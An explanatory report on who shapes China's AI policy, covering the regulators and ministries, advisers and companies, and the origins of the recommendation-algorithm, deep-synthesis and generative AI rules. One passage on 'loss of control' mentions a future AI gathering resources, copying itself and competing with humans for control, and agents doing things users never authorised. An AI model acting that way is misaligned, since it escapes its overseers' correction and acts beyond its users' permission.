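# Who shapes China's AI policy: companies, laboratories, academics and ministries

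## The bodies between China's leaders and its AI developers

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through binding regulations, technical standards and development plans. The leaders of the Chinese Communist Party set the direction and can stop anything they dislike, but officials in regulators and ministries do most of the drafting. These officials rely on state think tanks, university scholars and laboratories. They also hear from the companies that build the models, with varying degrees of openness, and journalists play a part too.

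The Party and the government are hard to separate, so together they are usually called the party-state. On paper, the government has an ordinary structure, with a legislature (the National People's Congress), a cabinet (the State Council), and ministries under the cabinet. The Party has its own parallel hierarchy, which rises from the Central Committee to the Politburo and then to the Politburo's small Standing Committee, led by Xi Jinping. The Party has the final say, which it exercises through direct reporting lines and Party committees inside the state bodies.

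The analyst Matt Sheehan described this system in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* after Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to open government talks on AI. By his account, the ministries, the internet regulator and the planning commission have issued almost all of China's AI regulations. The bodies above them give direction and approval and mostly stay out of the detail, though the State Council issued the two big development plans, in 2017 and 2025. Sheehan calls parts of his description informed speculation because outsiders see little of the turf wars, and the same caution applies to most writing on the subject.

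### How a Party commission uses a ministry as its office

A Party commission is a committee of senior leaders that settles policy in one field. Its members all have other jobs, so it needs an office with permanent staff to prepare papers, pass instructions to the ministries and check the results. The Party can build that office from scratch or give the job to a state body that already has the staff. Two of the bodies that matter most for AI work this way.

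The older case is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), it began in May 2011 as an office within the State Council's information office, part of the propaganda system, with orders to clean up the internet. In 2014 the Party merged it with the staff of a new leading group on cybersecurity under Xi, and in 2018 the Party made that group a full commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The State Council described the result as "a single institution with two nameplates". The institution serves the commission under its Party name and writes rules, grants licences and imposes fines under its state name. The same staff presumably do both jobs, though nobody outside can confirm it. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, now chairs the commission, so a CAC official's concern has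 to pass through few people to reach China's top leaders.

This arrangement limits what outsiders can learn about the CAC. The CAC usually publishes draft rules for 30 days of comment, as an ordinary agency would, but in 2022 DigiChina found no published organisation chart, budget or yearly rulemaking agenda. That year the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The Supreme People's Court had held in 2018 that the public generally has no right to information that Party organisations produce. Outsiders therefore rely on interviews, signatures on documents and a fair amount of inference to work out why the CAC acted as it did.

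The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) took on a similar double role in 2023. A reform plan that March created a Central Science and Technology Commission to settle strategy, choose major research projects and coordinate the national laboratories, with a restructured MOST as its executive body. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the plan in English as *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023). NPC Observer (2023), a site that follows the legislature, noted that the Party can create such bodies, and even turn some state agencies into Party ones, without the legislature's approval, as long as it does not reorganise the departments that formally make up the State Council.

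Whether MOST gained or lost from this is debatable. CSET's summary lists "a weakened Ministry of Science and Technology" among the plan's highlights, and the ministry did give up some of its work, such as agricultural research. Sheehan puts more weight on what it gained. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, chairs the new commission, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, directs its office. MOST now writes fewer rules but has better access to decision-makers.

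### Who does what

The CAC is the regulator that wrote and enforces the binding rules on recommendation algorithms (the software that picks what a user sees next), deepfakes, generative AI such as chatbots, and labels for AI-made material. It also runs the system under which companies must register models and test them before release. For most of the time it has regulated AI, its chief concern has been what officials call content security, or keeping politically or socially unacceptable material out of what platforms and models show. Over roughly the past two years, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have also begun to deal with psychological harm, cyberattacks that use AI, and the risks from agents, which are programs that carry out tasks largely on their own.

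The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's economic planning agency. Before 2023, its work on AI was mostly on computing infrastructure. ChatGPT came out at the end of a two-year crackdown on Chinese technology companies, and the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders. They apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though no one announced this. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from across the government, but he could not confirm it and does not know how well the coordination works.

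Anyone can check the order in which government bodies sign AI regulations. The NDRC signed the generative AI rules of July 2023 second, behind the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and Sheehan finds it in second place on key regulations since. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, Chinese officials measure influence partly by signature order, and budgets and careers depend on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) also treats the NDRC as an emerging coordinator, with task forces that seem to borrow staff from other ministries. There is fairly good evidence for this role, but not for how the NDRC carries it out.

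The NDRC's public assignment is the "AI+" initiative, a drive to use AI throughout the economy. It began as a slogan, and before the formal plan came out, Carnegie compared it to a meme that let officials everywhere mobilise money in its name. The State Council (2025) then set out the plan in an opinion dated 21 August and published five days later, and the NDRC leads its implementation. The plan covers six fields, which China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) lists as science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. The percentages count devices and software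 agents together, which probably makes the targets easier to reach than they sound.

The NDRC also oversees the National Data Administration, which the government created in 2023 to get more economic use out of data. The CAC had led on data until then, mainly by restricting it. The new agency's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan suggests may have been a political compromise.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes AI in factories, telecoms and other industries. It co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin told reporters in August 2026 that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards and that several cities were trying out ethics reviews. MOST had worked on ethics review for years, but MIIT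 took the lead when it became a final regulation in 2025. Much of the ministry's output is guidance for industry, such as the 17 tasks for joining AI to the telecoms sector that Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026) reported in June. It often issues such documents jointly. Seven other bodies, including the CAC, the NDRC and the commerce ministry, signed the plan for AI in manufacturing that MIIT (2026) posted in January.

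The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) probably led the drafting of the 2017 development plan, and its expert committees wrote China's early principles on AI ethics. Today it advises the leadership on where the science is going and funds large national projects. People at the ministry have told Sheehan it is meant to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House's science policy office, although MOST has a much larger role than OSTP in allocating money.

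Two security ministries have a stake in AI policy. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, enforces network security rules in companies and investigates cybercrime. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence and political security service, takes part in testing that concerns cyber vulnerabilities. The MSS seldom speaks publicly about AI, but its minister, Chen Yixin, did so in September 2026. He warned that the newest American models might seriously endanger the computer systems that China's essential services depend on, and named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

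The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls, so it is involved when technology or AI companies move across the border, though in sensitive cases the NDRC can bypass it and intervene. The foreign ministry represents China at the United Nations and in talks with other governments. Its arms control department coordinates AI work, and the department's head holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Asia Society judges that the foreign ministry has too little technical skill, rank and money to direct any of the other bodies.

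The foreign ministry's weakness is an extreme case of what Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". In Beijing, as in Washington, the people who can test frontier AI (today's most capable general-purpose models) tend to lack the power to act on the results, while the bodies with that power cannot run the tests. Many Chinese agencies can claim responsibility for some part of frontier AI risk, but none is clearly in charge of it.

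### Technical bodies, scholars, companies and provinces

Most of the people who understand the models work a level below the CAC, in bodies it oversees such as TC260 and CNCERT. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turns broad legal duties into specific tests. CNCERT is the national cybersecurity emergency response team. The two bodies published the 2025 edition of a national framework of AI risks. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported that a third edition replaced it in September 2026.

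The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under MIIT, and its experts have also worked closely with the CAC. In practice, CAICT leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members include companies, research institutes and state organisations. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is not formally part of the government, but Sheehan's contacts say it is under the NDRC.

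Tsinghua, in Beijing, stands out among the universities. Xue Lan, who heads its Institute for AI International Governance, also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and the institute's honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. Legal scholars such as Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, take part in the debate over regulation. The state also backs laboratories that do their own research, chiefly the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has a smaller institute for AI safety and governance under the scientist Zeng Yi. The same person may teach, advise a ministry and help run a laboratory, which makes it hard to tell on whose behalf they are proposing an idea.

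The companies range from the big platforms (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu) to younger developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. Several publish the parameters, or numbers, that their models acquire in training, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Developers argue that security teams can inspect and adapt such models for defence. Critics reply that anyone else can adapt them too, with little oversight.

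Provincial and city governments do much of the work of promoting AI. Liaoning, a province with a lot of old heavy industry, responded to AI+ by setting a goal of a 100-billion-yuan AI sector by 2027. Provinces can also restrict AI companies. According to reports that Carnegie cites, authorities in Zhejiang began to screen investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leadership, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff.

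### The policy funnel

How these people and offices produce a rule is the subject of an earlier paper by Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, which proposes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

1. Real-world roots. Something changes, such as a new technology, a business practice or a public grievance, and creates a problem. Economic and political conditions limit what a regulator can afford to do about it.
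2. Xi Jinping and Party ideology. The Party's way of seeing the world decides whether the change counts as a problem at all, and of what kind.
3. The "world of ideas". Scholars, think tanks, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions, within political bounds that are wider for AI than for a subject like Taiwan.
4. The Party and state bureaucracies. Officials turn some of those ideas into text, and compete over whose text it will be.

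Sheehan warns that rules often "pinball forward and backward" between the layers of the funnel rather than moving straight from top to bottom, and that the order and weight of the layers change with the issue. For example, the CAC finalised the deepfake rules on 25 November 2022. Five days later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials decided that the new rules were inadequate, and by April they had drafted another regulation that largely overlapped with the first.

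In 2023, Sheehan also argued that most of the activity on AI rules had taken place in the third and fourth layers, and that Xi was not personally managing the rules. He noted that state media had not credited Xi with directing them, though they often credit him in other fields, and that many provisions could be traced to particular scholars or think tanks. Xi has since devoted a Politburo session and a major speech to AI, so the second layer probably has more influence than it did then, although there is no sign that he settled the details of a regulation on either occasion.

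### How views travel upward

Experts influence policy most directly when an agency asks for their advice. The CAC often consults outside experts when it drafts a rule, including think tanks under MIIT and MOST, and a study commissioned at that stage can shape the rule before the public knows a draft exists. Standing expert committees offer advice more regularly. The committee attached to MOST issued governance principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, and some of its work still influences the wording of major documents, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China presented to other countries in 2023. The 2023 reform also kept a National Science and Technology Advisory Commission, which reports to the new Party commission.

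Engineers can influence policy when officials need technical detail. At the first meetings over algorithm filings, CAC staff reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company representatives resorted to metaphors. Regulators in that position learn from the companies they regulate. Drafting standards gives engineers a similar opportunity, because a regulation can require "safe" training data and leave a committee to decide what developers must measure.

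Public comment is the most visible route. In 2023, scholars used roundtables and articles to call for changes to the draft generative AI rules, while Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for similar ones. Outsiders can compare the draft with the final version, which was milder, but they cannot easily tell which critics the CAC listened to.

Internal reports are the hardest to trace. Chinese news agencies, think tanks and ministries write papers only for officials, known as *neican* ("internal reference"), and these seldom leak. Asia Society expects threat assessments from the CAC to reach top leaders quickly because Cai Qi sits above the agency. This inference from the organisation chart may well be right, but nobody has produced memos that confirm it. Asia Society also describes military teams in cities such as Shenzhen that watch for commercial breakthroughs and can pass assessments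 up a separate reporting chain.

A few experts address the Politburo directly. Its members hold regular study sessions, often with an outside lecturer, which People's Daily Online lists in *二十届中央政治局集体学习*. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured on the development and regulation of AI on 25 April 2025. Shi Jianzhong, a law professor, spoke on governing the online environment that November, and Yu Xiaohui of CAICT spoke on future industries in January 2026. The list records that each speaker also made proposals for the Politburo's work, but it does not include the proposals. Since the leadership chooses the subject and presumably approves the speaker, an invitation is better evidence of the speaker's standing than of their influence on the leaders' views.

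Meetings with business leaders have the same limitation. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the leadership invited prominent AI founders to high-level Party meetings, where they could make their case directly. Foreign executives sometimes get the same chance. On 13 October 2026, Ding Xuexiang discussed the development and governance of AI with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school, chaired by Apple's Tim Cook. Xinhua's official account, *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), consists mostly of Ding's remarks. Near the end it reports the visitors' praise for China's achievements, but it doesn't mention any concerns they may have raised.

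The press can also influence policy without being invited to, but only on subjects the censors allow. State media helped make recommendation algorithms a political problem in 2017, during a Party backlash against ByteDance's news apps. Some years later, journalists and academics who documented how algorithms put pressure on food-delivery workers helped get protections for those workers into the rules.

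### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which often confuses foreign readers of Chinese AI policy. English speakers who work on AI use "safety" for systems that do no harm and stay under control, and "security" for protection against attackers or protection of the state. In Chinese, readers have to work out the meaning from context.

Xi (2026) used the word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, five times in a single paragraph of *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*, his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. He began the paragraph with safety, asking countries to make AI *anquan* and controllable and to keep it always under human control. He ended it by opposing those who stretch the concept of "national *anquan*" in AI and put their own country's *anquan* above that of others. There the word means security,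 and the passage looks like a complaint about American technology restrictions. Translating the opening phrase as "secure and controllable" would change its sense a good deal, because Chinese officials have long used that same phrase for computer systems that do not depend on foreign suppliers.

Sometimes the context does not show whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In July 2024 a major Party meeting, the Third Plenum, called for a system of AI *anquan* supervision. Carnegie translates the word as "safety" and reports that some observers took the line as a sign that the government would do more about frontier risks. If the word is translated as "security", the line could describe what the CAC was already doing.

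"Loss of control" also needs careful reading. In general it means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The risk framework that the CAC oversaw in 2024 did not rule out an extreme case, in which a future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. There the term seems to mean a more everyday problem, an agent doing something its user never authorised.

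## Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, 2016 to 2022

China's first two detailed, binding regulations on uses of AI covered recommendation algorithms and software that fabricates images, sound and text. Both grew out of the CAC's concern with content security. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, worked backwards from the finished texts, looking for the first appearances of their key terms in state media and talking with advisers who had helped draft them. Much of what outsiders know about the origins of the two rules comes from his paper, but some of the links he draws are much better supported than others.

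### Toutiao and the missing editor

ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched the news app Toutiao ("Headlines") in 2012. Its software tracked what each user read and recommended more of the same. In 2016 Toutiao claimed 175 million monthly users, who spent an average of 76 minutes a day on it, according to TechNode's *Chinese state media criticizes AI-driven news distribution, naming Toutiao* (2017). That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that Toutiao was not a media organisation, so it had no duty to educate people or promote values. He said it existed to distribute information efficiently and give users what they wanted, and that it did not need an editor-in-chief.

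Earlier that year, Xi had told the official media that their surname must be "the Party". On 23 December the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published an editorial that answered Zhang without naming his app. It argued that the spread of algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary, because someone had to guide public opinion. The following July the paper published an article titled "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms". China Media Project, a research group that translated the article, wondered whether officials feared that readers would use such apps to filter out the Party's messages. In *Arguing with Robots*, Laskai mentions a Chinese friend who liked Toutiao mainly because it kept state media out of his feed.

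The attacks peaked between 18 and 20 September 2017, when the paper's website published three articles on consecutive days:

- "Algorithms Cannot Be Allowed to Decide Content" blamed the spread of vulgar material on the replacement of human editors by software.
- The next day's article warned that personalised feeds trap readers in an "information cocoon", where they never meet other viewpoints.
- The last article accused Toutiao of copyright abuses, and called on companies to discipline themselves and on the government to improve its rules.

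Sheehan sees the series as preparation for later policy. The CAC took almost four more years to publish a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms, so the articles probably did more to establish them as a problem than to determine how officials would respond.

ByteDance tried to appease its critics. That same September, Laskai reports, its executives showed an "anti-rumour database" to officials from the Party's propaganda department, the CAC and the press regulator. But in December the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers to criticise them for vulgar content and for running a news service without a permit. Two days later the company replaced the app's default feed with a "New Era Channel", named after one of Xi's slogans.

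In late March 2018 the state broadcaster, CCTV, accused Toutiao of showing users illegal medical advertisements. In April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned Neihan Duanzi, a ByteDance app for sharing jokes. Zhang posted an apology at about four in the morning on 11 April. *Tech Shame in the “New Era”* (Bandurski, 2018) translates most of it and compares it to a political self-confession. Zhang wrote that the company had relied too heavily on technology and had failed to see that "socialist core values" must guide it. Sixteen months earlier he had said that Toutiao didn't need an editor-in-chief, but he now promised to strengthen the responsibility of that post and to raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

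Some of the complaints about such apps were well founded. An employee of another news app told Sheehan that the team put more sexual content into people's feeds whenever user numbers dipped. But Sheehan thinks the Party mainly objected to losing control over which stories people saw. With newspapers and websites, it could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story, whereas Toutiao had given that decision to software.

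### Face swaps and the first attempts at a rule

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit username. In 2017 its owner used AI to put female celebrities' faces onto performers in pornographic films. The subject reached a wide public in China in February 2019, when a user calling himself "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another actress, Yang Mi. The clip spread quickly and caused an argument about copyright, actors' incomes and the right to one's own likeness. He took it down within two days and apologised.

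That April a subcommittee of the legislature working on the civil code announced a ban on using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. It explained that "some ministries", which it did not name, had raised the problem of deepfakes and asked for the code to cover face-swapping. The timing suggests that the clip helped prompt the ban, although ministries may have been discussing deepfakes before it appeared.

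Chinese journalists relied heavily on American work to explain deepfakes. Sheehan found that the first state media article on the technology, in August 2018, described a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to detect fake videos. Later articles cited research from New York University and a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed had helped make. A Beijing newspaper's report on Face Change Bro cited a video by the Carnegie Endowment, where Sheehan works.

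In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release. Users and journalists worried about privacy and misinformation, and reporters asked the CAC's deputy director whether he would regulate the app. In late November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued a regulation on online audio and video. It banned the use of deep learning (the technique behind most modern AI) to make fake news and required clear labels on fabricated material. Sheehan calls the regulation "likely a slapdash response" to Zao. He infers this from the dates, and the vague text is consistent with it. In a broader regulation on online content a month later, the CAC told platforms to promote "positive" material and to intervene manually in lists of trending topics.

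### The committee that studied the technology

While writing these stopgaps, the CAC also tried to learn how the technology worked. In early 2019 it had the AIIA set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee to study the role of AI in online content. CAICT led the committee in partnership with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Shi Lin, a director at CAICT, headed it.

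Through the AIIA, the CAC could consult industry in a setting where the state had strong influence. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, counted 567 named members in March 2020, of which 511 were companies. Yet government bodies and state-owned enterprises held nearly half of the vice-chair positions, the alliance's top tier. The CAC, NDRC, MIIT and MOST had led the alliance's creation in October 2017.

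The AIIA published a set of slides in 2020 that summarised the committee's first year. The committee had held workshops with scholars, think tanks and the big platforms, and had worked on three subjects:

- **Recommendation algorithms.** It drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect their right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020 the AIIA had turned these into an evaluation and certificate for "trustworthy" news recommendation.
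- **Deepfakes.** In January 2020 it asked companies to submit descriptions of software that made or detected deepfakes, along with any recommendations they had. It began drafting methods for evaluating detection tools and built a prototype system for managing fabricated video, about which little is known.
- **Content security.** It worked on standards and tools for using AI to find illegal or harmful material.

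A certificate didn't fully protect a company legally, but it showed where regulation was heading and helped the company sell products to government buyers. The committee's influence on the wording of the later rules is harder to show. The pledge's "right to choose" resembles the right to switch off recommendations that users gained in 2022, but the CAC's content regulation of December 2019 also mentioned users' choice, without defining it. The committee's work may have helped turn that phrase into a specific right, though the surviving record doesn't show this.

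In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee published a five-year outline for legal reform. It named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of internet problems that needed rules. Sheehan credits the CAC with "policy entrepreneurship", meaning that it had worked to make both subjects its own and get them onto the leaders' agenda. That is plausible, since the CAC had been the most active regulator on both, but nobody has published an account of how the two items got into the outline.

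### What the two regulations require

Once it had this mandate, the CAC began to draft. According to Sheehan, one of the CAC's bureaus usually writes a text, which goes to the other bureaus and then to other ministries. The CAC then publishes a draft for comment, revises it and sends it around the ministries again. More than 100 outside experts may advise on a single regulation, and some of them write passages. The CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law seems to have drafted both regulations.

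| | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Draft published | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| Final version signed | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 |
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Signatories | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security |
| Duties on content | Promote "mainstream" values; allow staff to intervene in front pages and trending lists; generate no fake news | Review users' prompts and the results; produce no fake news; put a digital watermark in all generated material and a visible label on anything that might mislead |
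| Duties to individuals | Let users switch off recommendations and delete the tags that describe them; avoid unreasonable price discrimination; protect workers whom algorithms schedule | Remind users to get a person's consent before they edit that person's face or other biometric features |

The CAC issued both drafts alone, and the other agencies joined for the final versions. The recommendation rule never uses the term "artificial intelligence". It covers several kinds of algorithm, including those that personalise feeds, rank search results, dispatch workers and generate content. It makes companies responsible for "algorithmic *anquan*", which DigiChina translates as "security". The duties that follow, such as content review, data protection and action against fraud, support that translation.

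The CAC warned in its official explanation of the rule that algorithms were threatening ideological security, social fairness and the rights of internet users, according to a commentary translated by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. The articles on Toutiao account for the concern about ideological security, but the clause on workers has a different history.

### Delivery riders and the clause on workers

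By 2020 about six million people in China delivered restaurant meals, nearly all for two platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. Algorithms assigned their orders, chose their routes, set their deadlines and determined their pay. On 8 September 2020 the magazine Renwu ("People"), which belongs to a state-owned publisher, published a six-month investigation into the riders' work. Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020) translates it into English and adds a commentary.

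A former manager of a Meituan delivery station told the reporters that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders who were late lost pay or got bad reviews, so they sped, ran red lights and rode against the traffic. One rider said he had seen a bus kill another rider at a junction and had not stopped because his own order was late.

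Much of the analysis came from sociologists. Sun Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had studied riders and delivery systems since 2017. She called the riders' traffic violations an "inverse algorithm", a practice that the system's deadlines had forced on them. She told the magazine that shorter deadlines were the main cause of the rise in accidents. Sheehan notes that Sun and other Chinese researchers drew on American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who had proposed studying algorithms as part of culture.

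Renwu's article had 3.16 million views through its original link on the social network Weibo alone. Ele.me responded by letting customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which critics saw as shifting responsibility to the customer. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of flexibility and promised more time in bad weather. State media joined the criticism, and a well-known television anchor called for more government oversight. By 10 November the CAC was urging companies not to make consumers "prisoners to algorithms". Chuang thought the phrase echoed Renwu's article, although the CAC was talking about customers rather than riders.

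The government acted on the riders' behalf the next summer. On 7 July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, told platforms to set deadlines with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". In August the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which included a clause on workers.

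In that draft, the clause was Article 17, which required companies to improve their scheduling and pay algorithms and included a general duty to protect workers' rights (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2021). The final text moved the clause to Article 20 and named the rights to pay and rest (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2022). However, the regulation sets no fines of its own for violating Article 20, so officials have to punish violations under other laws.

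The evidence for the magazine's influence is unusually good. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the clause was added because of the article and the public anger. The advisers are unnamed and only Sheehan has reported the conversations, but their account fits the dates and the clause's subject, which had little to do with the CAC's normal work. Sheehan suggests that the CAC reacts strongly to public anger because it sees it early, through monitoring and censoring online discussion.

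Officials wrote some of the riders' complaints into policy, but they were much less receptive to the riders' own protests. China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group, counted ten strikes by food delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019, according to Chuang. In February 2021 Chen Guojiang, who led an alliance of thousands of riders, posted a video accusing Ele.me of withholding holiday bonuses. Ele.me apologised. A week later the police detained Chen, and he was charged with "picking quarrels", as SupChina's *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system* (2021) reported.

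The clause had some effect inside the companies. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan told the regulator that it now calculates four delivery times for each order and uses the longest. Riders' lives probably did not improve much. In April 2026 the government told platforms to consult trade unions and worker representatives on pay and delivery times, according to Caixin Global's *China Tightens Algorithm Governance to Protect Gig Workers* (2026).

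### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

The second regulation began as a response to deepfakes, but instead of that word it uses "deep synthesis", a term that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, had been promoting. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report on AI-generated content that called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" label for the whole technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The report acknowledged the risks of fraud and election interference and reviewed American and European proposals for dealing with them. But it advised governments not to rush into regulation that might block useful applications. Tencent had many such applications in mind for its games, films and streaming services.

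Tencent continued to make this case in a broader white paper that July, urging regulators to "be prudent" and praising the technology as highly creative (Hao 2020, *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*). *Deepfakes for Good*, a summary of the paper, says Tencent called the technology "deepfake synthesis", though that may be a translator's compromise.

The evidence that Tencent influenced the regulation is mostly chronological. Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before the May 2020 report. The term became somewhat more common over the next year and a half, then appeared in the title of the CAC's draft in January 2022. The CAC presented its draft as a response to a December 2020 request from the Central Committee, which had still used the word "deepfakes", so the change seems to have happened during drafting. Sheehan doesn't know how it came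 about. Tencent's lobbyists may have asked for it, or the drafters may have adopted a term that had become common among specialists.

Tencent may have won the argument over the name, but Sheehan suggests that its report may also have widened the regulation's scope, to the company's disadvantage. Officials had been worried mainly about face-swapping. The report drew attention to the technology's other uses, and the final regulation covered generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. However, the CAC was probably moving towards a broad rule anyway. The 2019 regulation on audio and video already covered "deep learning, virtual reality or other new technologies", according to TechNode's *China targets deepfake content with new regulation* (2019), and the August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms referred to "generative or synthetic" algorithms in general.

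### The algorithm registry

Both regulations require companies to file information about certain algorithms with the CAC. The duty applies to services that have "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people, which describes almost any large platform. Within ten working days of launching such a service, the company must report its name, the algorithm's type and purpose, and the results of a self-assessment. If the papers are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to accept the filing and issue a number, which the company must display. The deep synthesis rule extended the registry to firms that supply the technology to other companies.

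On paper, the registry only records algorithms and does not license them. It came to work much more like licensing when officials later began to withhold acceptance from generative AI models until they were satisfied with them. The filings the CAC first made public in August 2022 contained short, non-technical descriptions, but its publicly available user manual shows that it also asks companies which datasets they used for training and whether the data include biometric or identity information.

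The idea of an algorithm registry has several possible sources. Chinese agencies already kept registries of many things, including websites, and the CAC had started one for blockchain services in 2019. The earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found came from the law professor Liu Deliang in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. Liu argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had manipulated its results for money. During the CAC's consultations on the recommendation rule, one expert pointed to New York City's new directory of algorithms. The public part of the Chinese registry looks rather similar, but it covers companies and most of its information goes to the state, whereas New York listed the algorithms that city agencies used so that citizens could check on their government.

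### Which changes have a known author

The final recommendation rules added a separate article against using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour. DigiChina, which compared the draft and final versions, and Sheehan both conclude that the market regulator was probably responsible. The regulator enforces competition law and had joined as a signatory after the draft. The CAC's draft had already banned "self-preferencing" and "improper competition", so the regulator seems to have expanded an existing concern.

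| Change | Probable source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff must be able to intervene in what algorithms promote | Party press and the CAC | Strong: the articles of 2016 and 2017, the penalties of 2018 and the 2019 content rule all pointed the same way |
| Clause on workers | Renwu's reporters, and the sociologists they consulted | Strong: unnamed advisers on the draft told Sheehan so |
| 2019 rule on fabricated audio and video | Public reaction to Zao | Inferred from the dates |
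| Separate article on monopolies | Market regulator | Inferred from its arrival as a signatory |
| The term "deep synthesis" | Tencent Research Institute | Tencent's use of the term is documented; how it reached the drafters is unknown |
| Algorithm registry | Existing Chinese registries, Liu Deliang or New York's directory | Each was available as a model; none is a proven source |

Sheehan similarly warns that the lines between events in his timeline of the recommendation rule "do not necessarily represent a causal relationship". The August 2021 draft banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version dropped the ban. The final version also only encouraged making search and ranking rules easier to understand, which the draft had required. Companies had obvious reasons to want both changes, but neither DigiChina nor Sheehan identifies who asked for them.

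## The generative AI rules of 2023

On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI. Three months later, it and six other agencies issued a much milder version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Scholars, lawyers and company representatives had criticised the draft in public, and several changes match what they asked for. But China's leaders were already turning away from strict regulation of technology companies, so the rules might have become milder even without the criticism.

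### From crackdown to catching up

In November 2020 financial regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, China's largest financial technology company. Over the next two years officials opened antitrust, data and financial cases against most of the big platforms, and fined Alibaba US$2.8 billion. Angela Zhang (2024) puts the companies' loss of market value at more than US$1 trillion in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and the Carnegie Endowment argues that the leadership thought it could tolerate the damage. Many in the Party also believed that Chinese AI had more or less caught up with American AI.

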